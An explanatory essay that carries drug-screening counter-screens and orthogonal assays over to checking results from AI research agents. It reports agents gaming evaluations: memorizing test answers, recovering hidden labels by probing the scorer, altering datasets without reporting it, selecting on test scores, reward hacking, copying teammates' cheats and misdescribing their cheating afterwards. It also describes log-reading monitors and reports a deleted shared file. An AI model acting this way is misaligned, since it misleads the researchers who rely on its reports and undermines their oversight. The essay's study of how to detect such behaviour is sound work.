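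A failed fresh implementation also matters less in machine learning than a failed resynthesis does in chemistry. A chemist who can't identify the active impurity can't make more of it, but a team can copy a program exactly without knowing why it works. A team that only wants to use the program can keep it. It needs fresh implementations when it wants to publish the idea, apply it to another model or build on it.

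### When the analysis is also left open

A fresh implementation still uses the original team's test. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) gave AI agents more freedom. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, then chose how to clean the data and build the statistical model. The three questions were whether soccer referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, whether AI help changes how long programmers take to complete tasks, and whether people who watch more TV news hold political views that fit their stated ideology more closely.

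A separate AI auditor accepted 3,303 (67%) of the 4,946 runs made with four language models. The accepted analyses still gave conflicting results, with some estimates for the TV question positive and others negative. Human teams also disagreed in an earlier study of the same soccer data, where 20 of 29 teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

The agents' instructions had a large effect on their conclusions. Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was probably false and told others to find as much support for it as possible. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed between these two groups by 34 percentage points on the TV question and 66 on the programming question. The auditor rejected more than half of the support-seeking runs, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made much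 less difference.

An agent told to improve a score is closer to the support-seeking position, so it is a poor choice to confirm its own result. A second agent should get the description without the hoped-for answer. The team should report every run it makes, because picking the best of several confirmations would bring back the selection problem.

The spread between runs also depends on how detailed the method description is. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the soccer study, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result, even though they were free to depart from the method. Runs from a detailed description therefore mainly test whether the reported steps produce the result, while runs from a looser one test whether the result holds under other reasonable choices.

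## Counter-screens for results that repeat but are wrong

Retests, fresh samples and new programs all keep the original test, so they can all miss a fault in the test itself. Screeners look for such faults with counter-screens. In some, they remove what the compound is supposed to act on, usually the target protein, and see whether the signal remains. In others, they remove a suspected source of error and see whether the signal disappears. Both kinds also work for the results of research agents.

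### How compounds imitate an effect

Aggregation is the most common cause of false hits in screens for enzyme inhibitors, as the beta-lactamase and cruzain screens showed. Aggregators are mostly greasy compounds that dissolve poorly in water and form particles. Proteins stick to these particles and stop working. The simplest test, which both screens used, is to add detergent and measure again.

Screeners can also raise the enzyme concentration. Each particle holds only a limited amount of protein, so extra enzyme weakens an aggregator's inhibition, whereas the IC50 of an ordinary inhibitor barely changes as long as there is far more compound than enzyme. Or they can spin the particles to the bottom of the tube in a centrifuge. If the liquid above no longer blocks the enzyme, the particles were causing the inhibition.

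Many assays measure light, and some compounds glow or absorb light at the wavelength the detector reads. In an assay where inhibition lowers the signal, a compound that absorbs light looks like an inhibitor, while one that glows can hide real inhibition. To test for this, screeners add the compound to the finished reaction product, when inhibiting the enzyme can no longer affect the signal, and check whether the reading changes.

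Assays in living cells often rely on luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow. Researchers link its gene to the process they are studying, so that more activity in that process means more light. A compound that blocks luciferase lowers the light without affecting the process. Such a compound can also raise the light by protecting luciferase from the cell's normal breakdown, so that the enzyme builds up. Screeners test suspect compounds on purified luciferase, or repeat the cell assay with a different light-producing enzyme.

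Screeners often add a reducing agent such as DTT to keep proteins working. Certain compounds react with it repeatedly, a process called redox cycling, and produce hydrogen peroxide, which damages the target. Each molecule can react many times, so a little compound makes a lot of peroxide. Screeners can measure the peroxide directly, with and without the reducing agent, or add catalase, an enzyme that destroys peroxide, and see whether the inhibition goes away.

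Other compounds bond permanently to thiols, the sulfur-containing groups found on many proteins. The usual test is to mix the compound with a simple thiol such as glutathione and look for the combined molecule with a mass spectrometer. A positive result does not always rule a compound out, because some approved drugs work by bonding to a thiol on their target. But the team then has to show that the compound does not bond to other proteins.

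### Detergent in the nsp13 screen

The coronavirus that causes COVID-19 uses an enzyme called nsp13 to unwind double-stranded genetic material. Zeng, Weissmann and colleagues (2021) screened more than 5,000 known drugs and drug candidates for compounds that block nsp13 (*Identifying SARS-CoV-2 antiviral compounds by screening for small molecule inhibitors*). Their assay used two paired strands of DNA, one with a fluorescent label and the other with a quencher that kept the label dark. When the enzyme pulled the strands apart, the label lit up.

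The team picked 35 of the stronger hits, and 27 of them inhibited the enzyme again in dose–response tests under the original conditions. When the team added detergent, only five of the 27 kept their potency.

However, besides changing the detergent in this step, the team replaced the DNA with RNA and raised the concentration of ATP, the enzyme's fuel, from 0.1 to 2 millimolar to bring the test closer to conditions in a cell. A drug that competes with ATP to bind the enzyme looks weaker when there is more ATP. Based on the team's measurements of how tightly the enzyme binds ATP, such a drug would have looked about nine times weaker even if it never aggregated.

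The team therefore ran a cleaner test on 15 compounds, changing only the detergent. Thirteen became more than four times weaker. These included 12 of the 22 compounds that had lost activity in the first detergent test, so aggregation probably explains most of the losses. The other ten were not retested this way. Detergent can also weaken a genuine inhibitor a little, because it forms tiny droplets that soak up greasy compounds, but that is unlikely to explain the change in a drug like navitoclax, whose IC50 rose from 0.74 micromolar to more than 250.

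The detergent test also cast doubt on two nsp13 inhibitors reported by other researchers, myricetin and SSYA10-001. With detergent, the IC50 of myricetin was about five times higher and that of SSYA10-001 nearly four times higher. The team then tested 12 more of its own hits, chosen because they were less greasy, and only one inhibited the enzyme as well with detergent as without it. In all, seven compounds from the screen passed the test.

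### A full triage of the Rtt109 screen

Dahlin, Sinville and colleagues (2013), in *A Cell-Free Fluorometric High-Throughput Screen for Inhibitors of Rtt109-Catalyzed Histone Acetylation*, put their hits through a sequence of checks. They were looking for antifungal drugs that inhibit Rtt109, a fungal enzyme that attaches acetyl groups to histones, the proteins that DNA winds around. Each reaction leaves behind coenzyme A, a molecule with a thiol. The assay used a probe that fluoresces after reacting with this thiol, so less light meant a less active enzyme. A compound that absorbed the light, or reacted with the probe or with coenzyme A, would also look like an inhibitor.

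The team tested 225,703 compounds, and 1,587 of them (0.7%) passed a threshold of three standard deviations. The average Z′ was 0.71, which is very good, but Z′ depends only on the control wells, so it does not measure how many of the hits are artifacts.

About a third of the way through the library, the team noticed what looked like aggregators among the hits and added detergent to the assay. The share of compounds that reduced the signal by at least half fell from 0.62% before the change to 0.18% after it. The two parts of the library contained different compounds, so the detergent may not account for the whole drop.

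Software then removed about half of the hits because their structures contained groups known to cause trouble. For the counter-screen, the team left out all the proteins and added ready-made coenzyme A, in amounts that matched the signals at 0% and 50% inhibition. Then they added the compound and the probe as usual. With no enzyme to block, any loss of light had to come from interference. The team dropped most compounds that interfered by more than 50%. They judged the milder cases one by one, since a compound can disturb the reading and still inhibit the enzyme.

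The team then ran dose–response tests. They dropped only compounds that showed no dose–response at all, but this still removed more than half of those remaining. They bought fresh samples of the rest, and about half had a measurable IC50. Nearly all of those passed a repeat of the counter-screen.

The team chose 54 of these compounds for an orthogonal assay, which used antibodies to measure the acetyl groups on the histones instead of the coenzyme A left behind. Only six compounds clearly reduced acetylation. A further assay, which tracked radioactive acetyl groups, confirmed three, or about one in 530 of the original hits.

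The 48 compounds that failed the antibody assay had already passed the structural filter, the counter-screen and two rounds of dose–response tests. Each counter-screen catches only the kind of interference it was designed for, and these compounds must have affected the original assay in some other way or been too weak for the antibody assay to detect. Dahlin and colleagues concluded that running the antibody assay earlier might have been cheaper and could have reduced the need for counter-screens.

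The triage may also have discarded real inhibitors. The team used garcinol, a known inhibitor of similar enzymes, to show that their assay worked, and garcinol inhibited Rtt109 in both orthogonal assays. But it contains a chemical group that the structural filter flags, so the filter would have removed it from the hit list.

### Matching tests for machine-learning results

The equivalent of leaving out the enzyme is to remove whatever the research agent says produced its gain, for example by setting the weight of a new loss term to zero. Other tests check for one particular artifact, as adding detergent does. The pairs in the table are inferences from how each error arises.

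| Artifact | Test | Sign of a false gain |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Score the program on a hidden split | The gain shrinks or disappears |
| Leakage | Shuffle the labels and run everything again | The score stays above chance |
| Leakage | Search for test items in the training data | Matches, and a lower score without them |
| Scoring bug | Score the same outputs with a second, independently written scorer | The two scorers disagree |
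| Weak baseline | Give the baseline equal tuning and computing time | The baseline catches up |
| Exploited evaluation | Read the logs, repair the scorer and score again | The score falls after the repair |

### Leakage

A hidden split is a held-out set that the agent cannot see or query. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, the study in which one agent memorized Quran recitations, ran the same loop before and after adding a hidden split. The agents had to identify the verses in a speech-recognition transcript and divide the transcript by verse. The score was the sum of three kinds of error, so lower was better, and the empty starting program scored 2.0.

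In the first round, the agents could see all 258 recordings that determined their scores. Claude Code's three runs averaged 0.078 and OpenAI's Codex runs averaged 0.007, where lower is better. After 13 experiments, about where Claude stopped, Codex was only modestly ahead, at 0.026 to 0.044. Its decisive lead came later, largely from special cases for single recordings. Codex's final programs had 19 to 41 verse numbers written directly into the code, while Claude's had none. The scoring script made memorization easy by printing the correct verses whenever a program got a recording wrong.

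For the second round, the designers hid 107 of the recordings, stopped printing the correct answers, told both agents that a hidden set existed, and isolated the runs from one another. None of the final programs contained memorized verse numbers. In its conclusion, the paper attributes this to "one paragraph of disclosure", but the experiment can't show that because the designers made all four changes at once. The first two changes left the agents with little to memorize or to gain by memorizing.

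Codex still overfit to the visible data. In two of its three runs, its error was about ten times higher on the hidden recordings (0.087 and 0.079) than on the visible ones (0.0075 and 0.0082). But its main algorithm had a lower average error on hidden recitations than Claude's (0.085 versus 0.121). These averages leave out a penalty for mistaking ordinary speech for recitation. Only two hidden recordings tested this, and one Codex run got one of them wrong, which added 0.5 to its score. So although Codex had memorized answers in the first round, it was capable of good work, and rejecting its program outright would have discarded whatever was sound in it.

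A hidden split works only if the agent cannot reach it. In early attempts at the second round, one agent looked at another run's unfinished solution through shared files, and another ran in a folder where the hidden recordings were visible. The designers discarded both runs and then started each new one from a fresh copy of the project with no hidden data or trace of other runs.

Shuffling the labels breaks the link between inputs and answers that the program is supposed to learn. The team randomly reassigns the correct answers across the whole dataset, then runs the agent's program from data preparation to final score. With two equally common answers, a program with no leak should score about 50%. On 10,000 test items, chance moves this by only about half a point, so a score of 53% would be strong evidence that test answers were reaching the training stage. The shuffle has to come before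 data preparation because leaks often happen there, for instance when a program uses all the labels to decide which inputs to keep.

This test misses duplicates, since two copies of the same item will usually get different random labels. It also misses an input that reveals the answer, such as a column filled in only after the outcome was known, because the shuffle breaks the link between that input and the outcome too. Someone has to look at the inputs to find that kind of problem.

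An overlap search checks for duplicates, including near matches such as long shared runs of words. In the Quran study, the designers compared transcripts and found that 20 of the 22 recordings once used to tune their old, hand-built program were also in the new dataset. Although the overlap favored the old program, its error on the hidden recordings was 0.760, compared with 0.079 for the best agent's program.

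When a result depends on a large language model, a team often can't search the model's training data for the test data because the developer hasn't published it, so testing on new data is safer. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) invented a task that could not have been on the internet: classifying strings of colored shapes according to a hidden rule. They gave it to Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out whole research projects and write the papers.

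To check for leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random without telling the systems. Even a program that had learned the rule perfectly would match only about 80% or 70% of the labels. A score clearly above that ceiling would mean something was wrong.

Neither system looked at the test data during training, but comparing scores with the ceiling revealed that both sometimes changed the dataset without reporting it. One of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored 71.0% against a ceiling of 70%, and it had used only part of the dataset. An excess of one point could easily be chance on a smaller test set. In another run, the system made up a synthetic dataset. Its papers mentioned neither change. The AI Scientist v2 often made similar changes, and its papers sometimes left them out, though some of the resulting scores were above the ceiling.

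Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems choose which experiments to write up. They took five finished experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed only the test scores, so the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. Both systems favored experiments with strong test scores even when the other scores were weak. Selecting on the test set in this way inflates the reported result even if no test item reaches the training data.

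### A search that saw the future

Information other than test answers can also leak. *Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes AI agents that built a program to play Hearthstone Battlegrounds, an online card game for eight players. The agents wrote a simulator of the game, trained the program in it and tested new versions against people on the game's ranked ladder. In 20 days, they ran about 10,000 experiments and released 23 versions. Their main measure in the simulator was how often the program finished first.

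Adding a search step seemed to raise the first-place rate by 23.6 percentage points. The search made copies of the current game, tried different moves in them and picked the move that worked best. But each copy included the state of the random-number generator, which determines every later card offer and every random event in a fight, so the search was testing moves against what would actually happen next. When the agents gave each copy a new random state, the change was −0.65 ± 1.14 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

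Repeating the test on more games would not have exposed this error, because the search had access to future random outcomes in every game. Like detergent in an assay, the new random state removed the suspected cause without changing the rest of the search.

In another case, the simulator's results matched those of live games only because two faults canceled out. Opponents were too strong in the late game, and the simulator overstated how fast the program's own side grew. After the agents fixed both faults, the simulated first-place rate rose to between 43% and 49%. The agents also ran into the winner's curse. The best of many saved versions was 1.2 to 2.1 points ahead on the seeds used to choose it, but 0.7 points behind on new ones.

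The tenth version's simulated and live results diverged sharply. In the simulator, it finished first in 24.2% of games, up from 12.8% for the previous version. On the live ladder, its rating fell from 8,968 to 7,658 within 32 games. The software connecting the program to the game failed in 18 of those games, so the fall is a poor measure of how well the program played. The agents attributed the fall to both these failures and a weakness in the early and middle game that the simulated opponents had not exposed. After repairs and more training, the eleventh version reached a rating of 10,910.

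Live games led to 184 corrections, most of them to how the program received information about the game or to the software that connected it. By the end of the project, the program was rated about 15,000, among the top 100 on its server.

### Scoring bugs and weak baselines

A bug in the scoring code can reward the same wrong behavior in every run. A team can look for such a bug by having someone write a second scorer from the metric's description, without seeing the first, and running both on the same saved outputs. Comparing the scores item by item is better than comparing totals, because errors can cancel out in the totals. If an agent writes the second scorer, it should not be the agent whose result is being tested.

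Ma and Wang's agents found a bug this way in the code that fed the player its information, which had separate versions for the simulator and the live game. In replays of live games, the player sold all its cards in one turn far more often than in the simulator, and the agents traced this to one input that the two versions encoded differently. They now compare the two versions bit by bit before each release.

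Running controls through the scorer, as one would with an assay, takes less work. The empty program in the Quran study was a negative control, and it scored 2.0 as it should. The designers also scored the correct answers as a positive control. These should have scored exactly 0 but scored about 0.008 because two recordings had inconsistent labels. Two Codex runs scored lower than the correct answers, which would have been an obvious warning without that explanation. A second scorer would have missed the inconsistent labels, since both scorers would use them.

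Weak baselines are harder to spot because every number in the comparison can be accurate. If an agent tries 700 changes to its own method and none to the baseline, its method may win only because it was tuned more. To make the comparison fair, the team gives the baseline the same number of attempts and the same computing time, picks its best version by the same rule, and compares the best version of each on new data. This roughly doubles the computing needed, so it makes sense only for a result that has passed the less demanding tests.

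In an equal comparison, Ma and Wang trained two copies of the same saved player for the same length of time, one against opponents adjusted to match those in real games and the other against unadjusted ones. The copy trained against adjusted opponents finished first in 27.2% of simulated games, and the other in 20.9%. The Quran study's comparison with the old program is much less equal. The agents' best program had about a tenth of the old program's error, but nobody had tuned the old program for that measure, and no human had tried the task with the same one-hour limit.

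An agent can also make the comparison easier by choosing an easy benchmark. Luo and colleagues gave two systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, a list of 20 datasets of varying difficulty and asked each to pick four. When the list included the best previous result on each dataset, 47% of The AI Scientist v2's choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when the list left those results out. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored difficulty and took the first four datasets in 82% of its selections, regardless of how the list was ordered. A team can prevent both problems by fixing the benchmarks before the search starts.

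### Exploited evaluations

Some agents raise their scores by attacking the evaluation, for example by tampering with the scoring code or finding the answers. AI researchers call this reward hacking. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

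The table shows eight of the 20 models. The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates may not apply to research agents, whose tasks are longer and often have a target score to beat. But even a low rate can matter in a search, because cheating raises the score and the search keeps the highest scores. Suppose an agent tries 700 changes and cheats on 0.8% of them, or about six. If all six reach a final list of 20, they would make up more than a quarter of it.

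The main way to find such cases is to read the logs of what the agent did. The UK AI Security Institute uses a language model to read an agent's full record of reasoning and actions and flag cheating. It checked this monitor against examples that people had identified by hand, and treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

Auditing runs for cheating can substantially lower a measured success rate. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited all 1,518 runs. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, which left an honest success rate of 26.1%. The strictest warnings cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four of the models cheated more when warned. NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating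 in only 0.3% of the logs it audited from Cybench, a set of security exercises. The agency had people confirm each case, but its tool may have missed others. The two audits also covered different sets of runs, so the gap doesn't show which was more accurate.

Asking the agent is a poor substitute for reading its log. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that models in the UK institute's tests called their cheating wrong less than half the time when asked about it afterwards. Reading only the final paper is not much better. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for methodological faults in AI-generated research, and it was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code as well.

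A team can learn from a log that an agent cheated, but not how much of its gain was real. To measure the real gain, the team has to close the loophole and rescore both the agent's program and the baseline, much as Fulcrum reran Fable's image-classifier program without the illegitimate changes. The repaired scorer may also have loopholes, so the team should read the logs again if the search continues.

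Shared logs can also spread cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, which could see a log of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when the log labeled it as rejected. The habit carried over to a new problem with an empty log, where 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not.

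In a loop like autoresearch, the agent reads its own log before proposing the next change, so a false result can influence later proposals, which can't happen between compounds in a drug screen. The team should keep the full log for the audit and give the searching agents a copy with the exploits removed. Honest mistakes can stay in that copy. Ma and Wang's agents kept every overturned finding in their shared record, next to its correction, so that later sessions would not repeat the error.

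## Testing the result with an independent measurement

In the Rtt109 screen, the antibody assay rejected 48 of 54 compounds that had passed every earlier check. It was an orthogonal assay, which measures the same effect in a different way. A counter-screen looks for one known fault, but an orthogonal assay can also expose a fault that nobody thought of, provided the two methods don't share it. When a compound fails the orthogonal assay, the result doesn't reveal why, and the assay may be too insensitive to detect a weak effect.

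Standard ways to retest a hit include radioactive assays and mass spectrometry. In a radioactive assay, the enzyme moves a labeled atom, and the team measures how much of the label ends up in the product. A mass spectrometer identifies the product by its mass. A compound's color or glow has little effect on either method, but an aggregator can still look like a real hit in both because it does stop the enzyme.

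Other methods measure binding directly, without measuring the reaction. In surface plasmon resonance, the team fixes the protein to a thin metal film, and light reflected from the film changes when a compound sticks to the protein. A crystal structure also shows where in the protein the compound sits. Neither method proves that the binding has a useful effect.

### PTC124 and the firefly enzyme

Some genetic diseases are caused by a nonsense mutation, a stop signal within a gene that makes cells stop building the protein too early. PTC Therapeutics, a US drug company, looked for a compound that would make cells read through this signal. *Therapeutic suppression of premature termination codons* describes the company's screen of about 800,000 compounds in human cells carrying a firefly luciferase gene with such a mutation. Cells that read through the stop would make complete luciferase and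 glow. Chemists developed the hits into PTC124, later named ataluren and sold as Translarna. *PTC124 targets genetic disorders caused by nonsense mutations* (2007) suggested that the drug might treat a large group of genetic disorders.

In *Mechanism of PTC124 activity in cell-based luciferase assays of nonsense codon suppression*, Auld, Thorne and colleagues (2009) offered a different explanation for the glow. They had already found many luciferase inhibitors in PTC124's chemical family, and they found that PTC124 itself blocked purified firefly luciferase at 7 nanomolar, a very low concentration. Among PTC124, its chemical relatives and two unrelated luciferase inhibitors, the compounds that blocked the enzyme most strongly also gave the strongest apparent readthrough.

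On this explanation, PTC124 raises the light as some other luciferase inhibitors do, by letting the enzyme build up in the cell. The liquid that screeners add to read the signal contains enough of luciferase's fuel to displace the inhibitor, and the extra enzyme then produces more light. In a test with trypsin, which digests proteins, luciferase survived about twice as long with PTC124. *Molecular basis for the high-affinity binding and stabilization of firefly luciferase* later reported a crystal structure of the two together, which showed that luciferase itself makes the actual inhibitor by combining PTC124 with ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy.

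Testing PTC124 on purified firefly luciferase was a counter-screen. Auld and colleagues also ran an orthogonal test, with the mutation in the gene for a different light-producing enzyme, from the sea pansy. PTC124 had no effect there, while two antibiotics known to cause readthrough still worked. The second reporter can also produce false hits, because a compound that inhibits the sea pansy enzyme imitated readthrough in that assay. Using both reporters is still useful because the inhibitors of firefly luciferase did not affect the sea pansy enzyme. In a statement from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, Auld suggested that teams using luciferase screens consider adding a test of this kind.

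Optimizing the compound after the screen probably made the problem worse. The developers made thousands of variants and chose among them using the firefly assay. The resulting drug, PTC124, was a luciferase inhibitor roughly 20 times stronger than the best related compounds in an unoptimized library. An agent that keeps building on its highest-scoring edit can strengthen an artifact in the same way.

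McElroy, Nomura and colleagues thought the sea pansy test was too insensitive to settle whether PTC124 also causes real readthrough. In *A Lack of Premature Termination Codon Read-Through Efficacy of PTC124 (Ataluren)* (2013), they compared PTC124 with G418, one of the antibiotics, in a wider set of assays. In cells with the firefly gene and the false stop, G418 raised the signal to 148 times its normal level and PTC124 raised it to 1.7 times. Without the false stop, PTC124 still raised the signal to 1.9 times its normal level, but G418 did not raise it. They also tried a different enzyme, antibody tests for full-length collagen, and 12 versions of a fluorescent protein gene that covered every kind of stop signal. G418 worked in all of these assays and PTC124 in none.

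The developers base their case on evidence that doesn't depend on luciferase. They reported more full-length protein from disease genes and partial recovery in mice. *Advances in therapeutic use of a drug-stimulated translational readthrough* (2018) also lists positive results from other laboratories in models of several diseases. Auld and colleagues accept that PTC124 may cause readthrough as well as inhibit luciferase. They object that nobody could have told the two effects apart at the start, because every assay that led to the discovery used firefly luciferase.

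Regulators had to judge whether the drug helps patients. According to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) page *Translarna*, the EU conditionally authorized it in July 2014 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. A further trial found no benefit in the patients expected to gain most, and EMA could draw no conclusion from patient registries. The European Commission declined to renew the authorization on March 28, 2025, though PTC Therapeutics (2025) noted that individual EU countries could still allow its use. The drug also remained available in the UK's National Health Service, according to Duchenne UK's *European Commission decides not to renew the market authorisation of Translarna*.

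The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had rejected an application for the drug years earlier but accepted a new one for review in 2024, according to AJMC (2024), a health-care journal. PTC Therapeutics (2026) withdrew the new application on February 12, 2026, after the FDA indicated that the data were unlikely to show substantial evidence of effectiveness. In its *Update to the U.S. Duchenne Community*, the company maintains that several clinical studies did show it and blames "differences in data interpretation". The clinical record doesn't settle how the drug works, since a compound could cause a little readthrough but help patients too little to measure.

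### When two tests share their errors

Suppose each of two tests passes 10% of false results. If their errors are independent, only 10% × 10% = 1% of false results pass both. If the same false results fool both tests, 10% pass both and the second test has added nothing. When the errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that passes both is

0.01 + 0.09 × ρ.

Even a modest correlation between the tests raises the share considerably. With ρ at 0.2, it is 2.8%, nearly three times the figure for independent tests, and with ρ at 0.5 it is 5.5%.

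In the earlier example of 700 changes, one retest left about 9 real gains and 24 false ones, nearly all of them artifacts. Suppose an orthogonal test then passes 80% of the real gains and 10% of the false ones, regardless of what caused them. About 7 real gains and 2 or 3 false ones remain, so 75% of the list is real. But if half of the artifacts come from a fault that also affects the new test, about 12 false gains remain and 36% of the list is real. In both cases, the team would see two tests agree on the gains that remain.

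### What makes two evaluations independent

A machine-learning team can change several things between the first evaluation and the second. The table is an inference from how the errors arise.

| What changes | Error it can expose | Error that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Lucky scores and memorized answers | A shortcut present in both datasets |
| Scoring code | A bug in the first scorer | Wrong labels that both scorers use |
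| Model family | A gain that depends on one model's quirks | A flaw in the data or the metric |
| Scale | A gain that exists only in small models or short runs | Leaked test data |
| Task | A gain tied to one benchmark's format | A weak baseline used for both tasks |

Karpathy's check on a larger model changed the scale and the measure, and *Build, Don't Play* replaced the simulator with live play. A check that differs from the original test in more ways is less likely to share its errors, but a failure is also harder to interpret. For example, an edit that helps a small model but not a large one may still be a real improvement for small models.

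The second test also has to be kept out of the search, however different it is from the first, or the search will select results partly for passing it.

### One score on labels the search never read

In *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents improved programs that predict properties of drug-like molecules, such as how quickly the liver clears them. The study covered 36 prediction tasks in three benchmark collections, and the baseline was already strong. In each search, the agents could edit only one part of the program: the description of the molecules, the model code, or the training data, to which they could add published measurements.

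After a search, the team certified the result by freezing the configuration with the best validation score, retraining it from scratch and scoring it once on test molecules whose labels the search had never accessed. The table gives the average improvement over the baseline, first in the search and then on the test molecules.

| Collection | New molecular features | New model code | Added data |
|---|---|---|---|
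| TDC (22 tasks) | 1.3% → 0.1% | 4.1% → 0.3% | 3.2% → 1.3% |
| MoleculeNet (10 tasks) | 2.0% → 1.0% | 1.8% → 2.3% | 0.1% → 0.1% |
| Polaris (4 tasks) | 2.8% → −1.4% | 6.6% → 4.2% | 2.2% → −1.9% |

The average gain over the nine searches shrank from 2.7% to 0.7%. The new model code for TDC was the best of 100 trials on small validation sets, and Ning and colleagues attribute the drop in its score to the winner's curse, the result of selecting from noisy scores. The data added for Polaris improved the validation score but made the test score worse, probably because the measurements came from assays too different from the ones behind the test set.

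A leakage check would not have caught the Polaris failure because the data had already passed one. The team's filter removed any outside record that matched or closely resembled a test molecule, and rejected three whole files that each contained 64% to 89% of a task's test molecules.

Some gains held up well. Added data improved the test score by 17% on one TDC task, predicting which drugs the liver enzyme CYP2C9 breaks down, and by 8% on another, predicting how long a drug stays in the body. The new model code for Polaris kept about two-thirds of its gain. On Polaris, the agents gained 4.2%, while a standard AutoML program with the same number of trials gained 0.6% to 1.0%, but that comparison covers only four tasks.

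Ning and colleagues also report a combined result, which uses the kind of change with the best validation score on each task. It gained 1.3% on TDC, 1.1% on MoleculeNet and 4.2% on Polaris. The first two averages depend heavily on single tasks. The CYP2C9 task accounts for about 60% of the TDC gain, and without the best MoleculeNet task, the average gain on the other nine is slightly below zero. On MoleculeNet, the new model code alone did better than the combination, probably because choosing separately for each task gave more chances to pick a change that had scored well by luck.

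### Weak-to-strong methods on other tasks

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), an Anthropic study, went further and changed the task. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. This stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels.

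The agents searched for methods on a task where the model predicts which of two chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and scored 0.23. The agents scored 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000.

The 0.97 is a search score, although the researchers call the data behind it a held-out test set. The agents never saw the labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time. Some trained with many seeds and built on the model that scored highest by chance, and some recovered correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each patch.

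The transfer tests are better evidence. The researchers took two of the agents' ideas to math and coding, where the model judges whether a solution is correct. They could retune the settings but not change the method. The best idea worked on both tasks. The other worked on math but failed on coding because it relies on the strong model's guesses before any training, and those are much weaker for code.

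The team then tried one of the top ideas, which had scored 0.78 in the search, in production training with Claude Sonnet 4. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be right, partly from the strong model's own preference between the two replies, and trains on the corrected labels. It gained 0.5 points on held-out data, which was within the noise. Sonnet's measured preferences were too slight to correct many labels. The researchers suspect their measurement was poor, because they only had the model pick A or B in a single token. The trial may therefore have been too insensitive to test the idea, but the method's search performance didn't carry over to production without further work.

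Wen and colleagues also found that new data can share an old dataset's faults. Agents working directly on the math task noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right. On the coding task, they worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which models tended to be right. They also ran the code to check whether it worked, which bypassed the supervision problem. Methods that exploited patterns in the data still scored well on a separate test set of different or harder problems, because it contained the same patterns. The researchers therefore ran the main search on chat and kept math and coding for the transfer tests. They recommend searching on several datasets at once and then testing on new ones.

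### Hidden benchmarks for ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) followed much of that advice in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that would reduce one of ten faults in small open models, such as deception, sycophancy or giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents saw scores on three to five benchmarks per fault but none of the test questions. The overall score was a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't score well by fitting a single benchmark.

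The agents did not know that a further benchmark existed. The top method from the search beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark for all ten faults. In a separate experiment, agents that optimized only one benchmark did not find a method that generalized.

The hidden benchmarks differed in how independent they were. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions planted in the material it is processing, the hidden test used an agent with tools instead of plain text. For power seeking, the hidden test used new games from a benchmark the research agents had already optimized for.

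Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer an independent test of the methods they chose. They also tested those methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains held. In Petri, an audit in which one AI model invents scenarios and another judges the conversation, the retrained models behaved better for almost every fault and conversation length.

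Petri shares no questions or format with the benchmarks, so it is a good orthogonal test. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, and another Claude model designed the methods, so the two may share blind spots about what counts as bad behavior. Human judges would reduce that risk. Petri results sometimes differed from the search scores. When the researchers made agents look for more novel methods, the search scores were as good as before or better, but on Petri the new method scored much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

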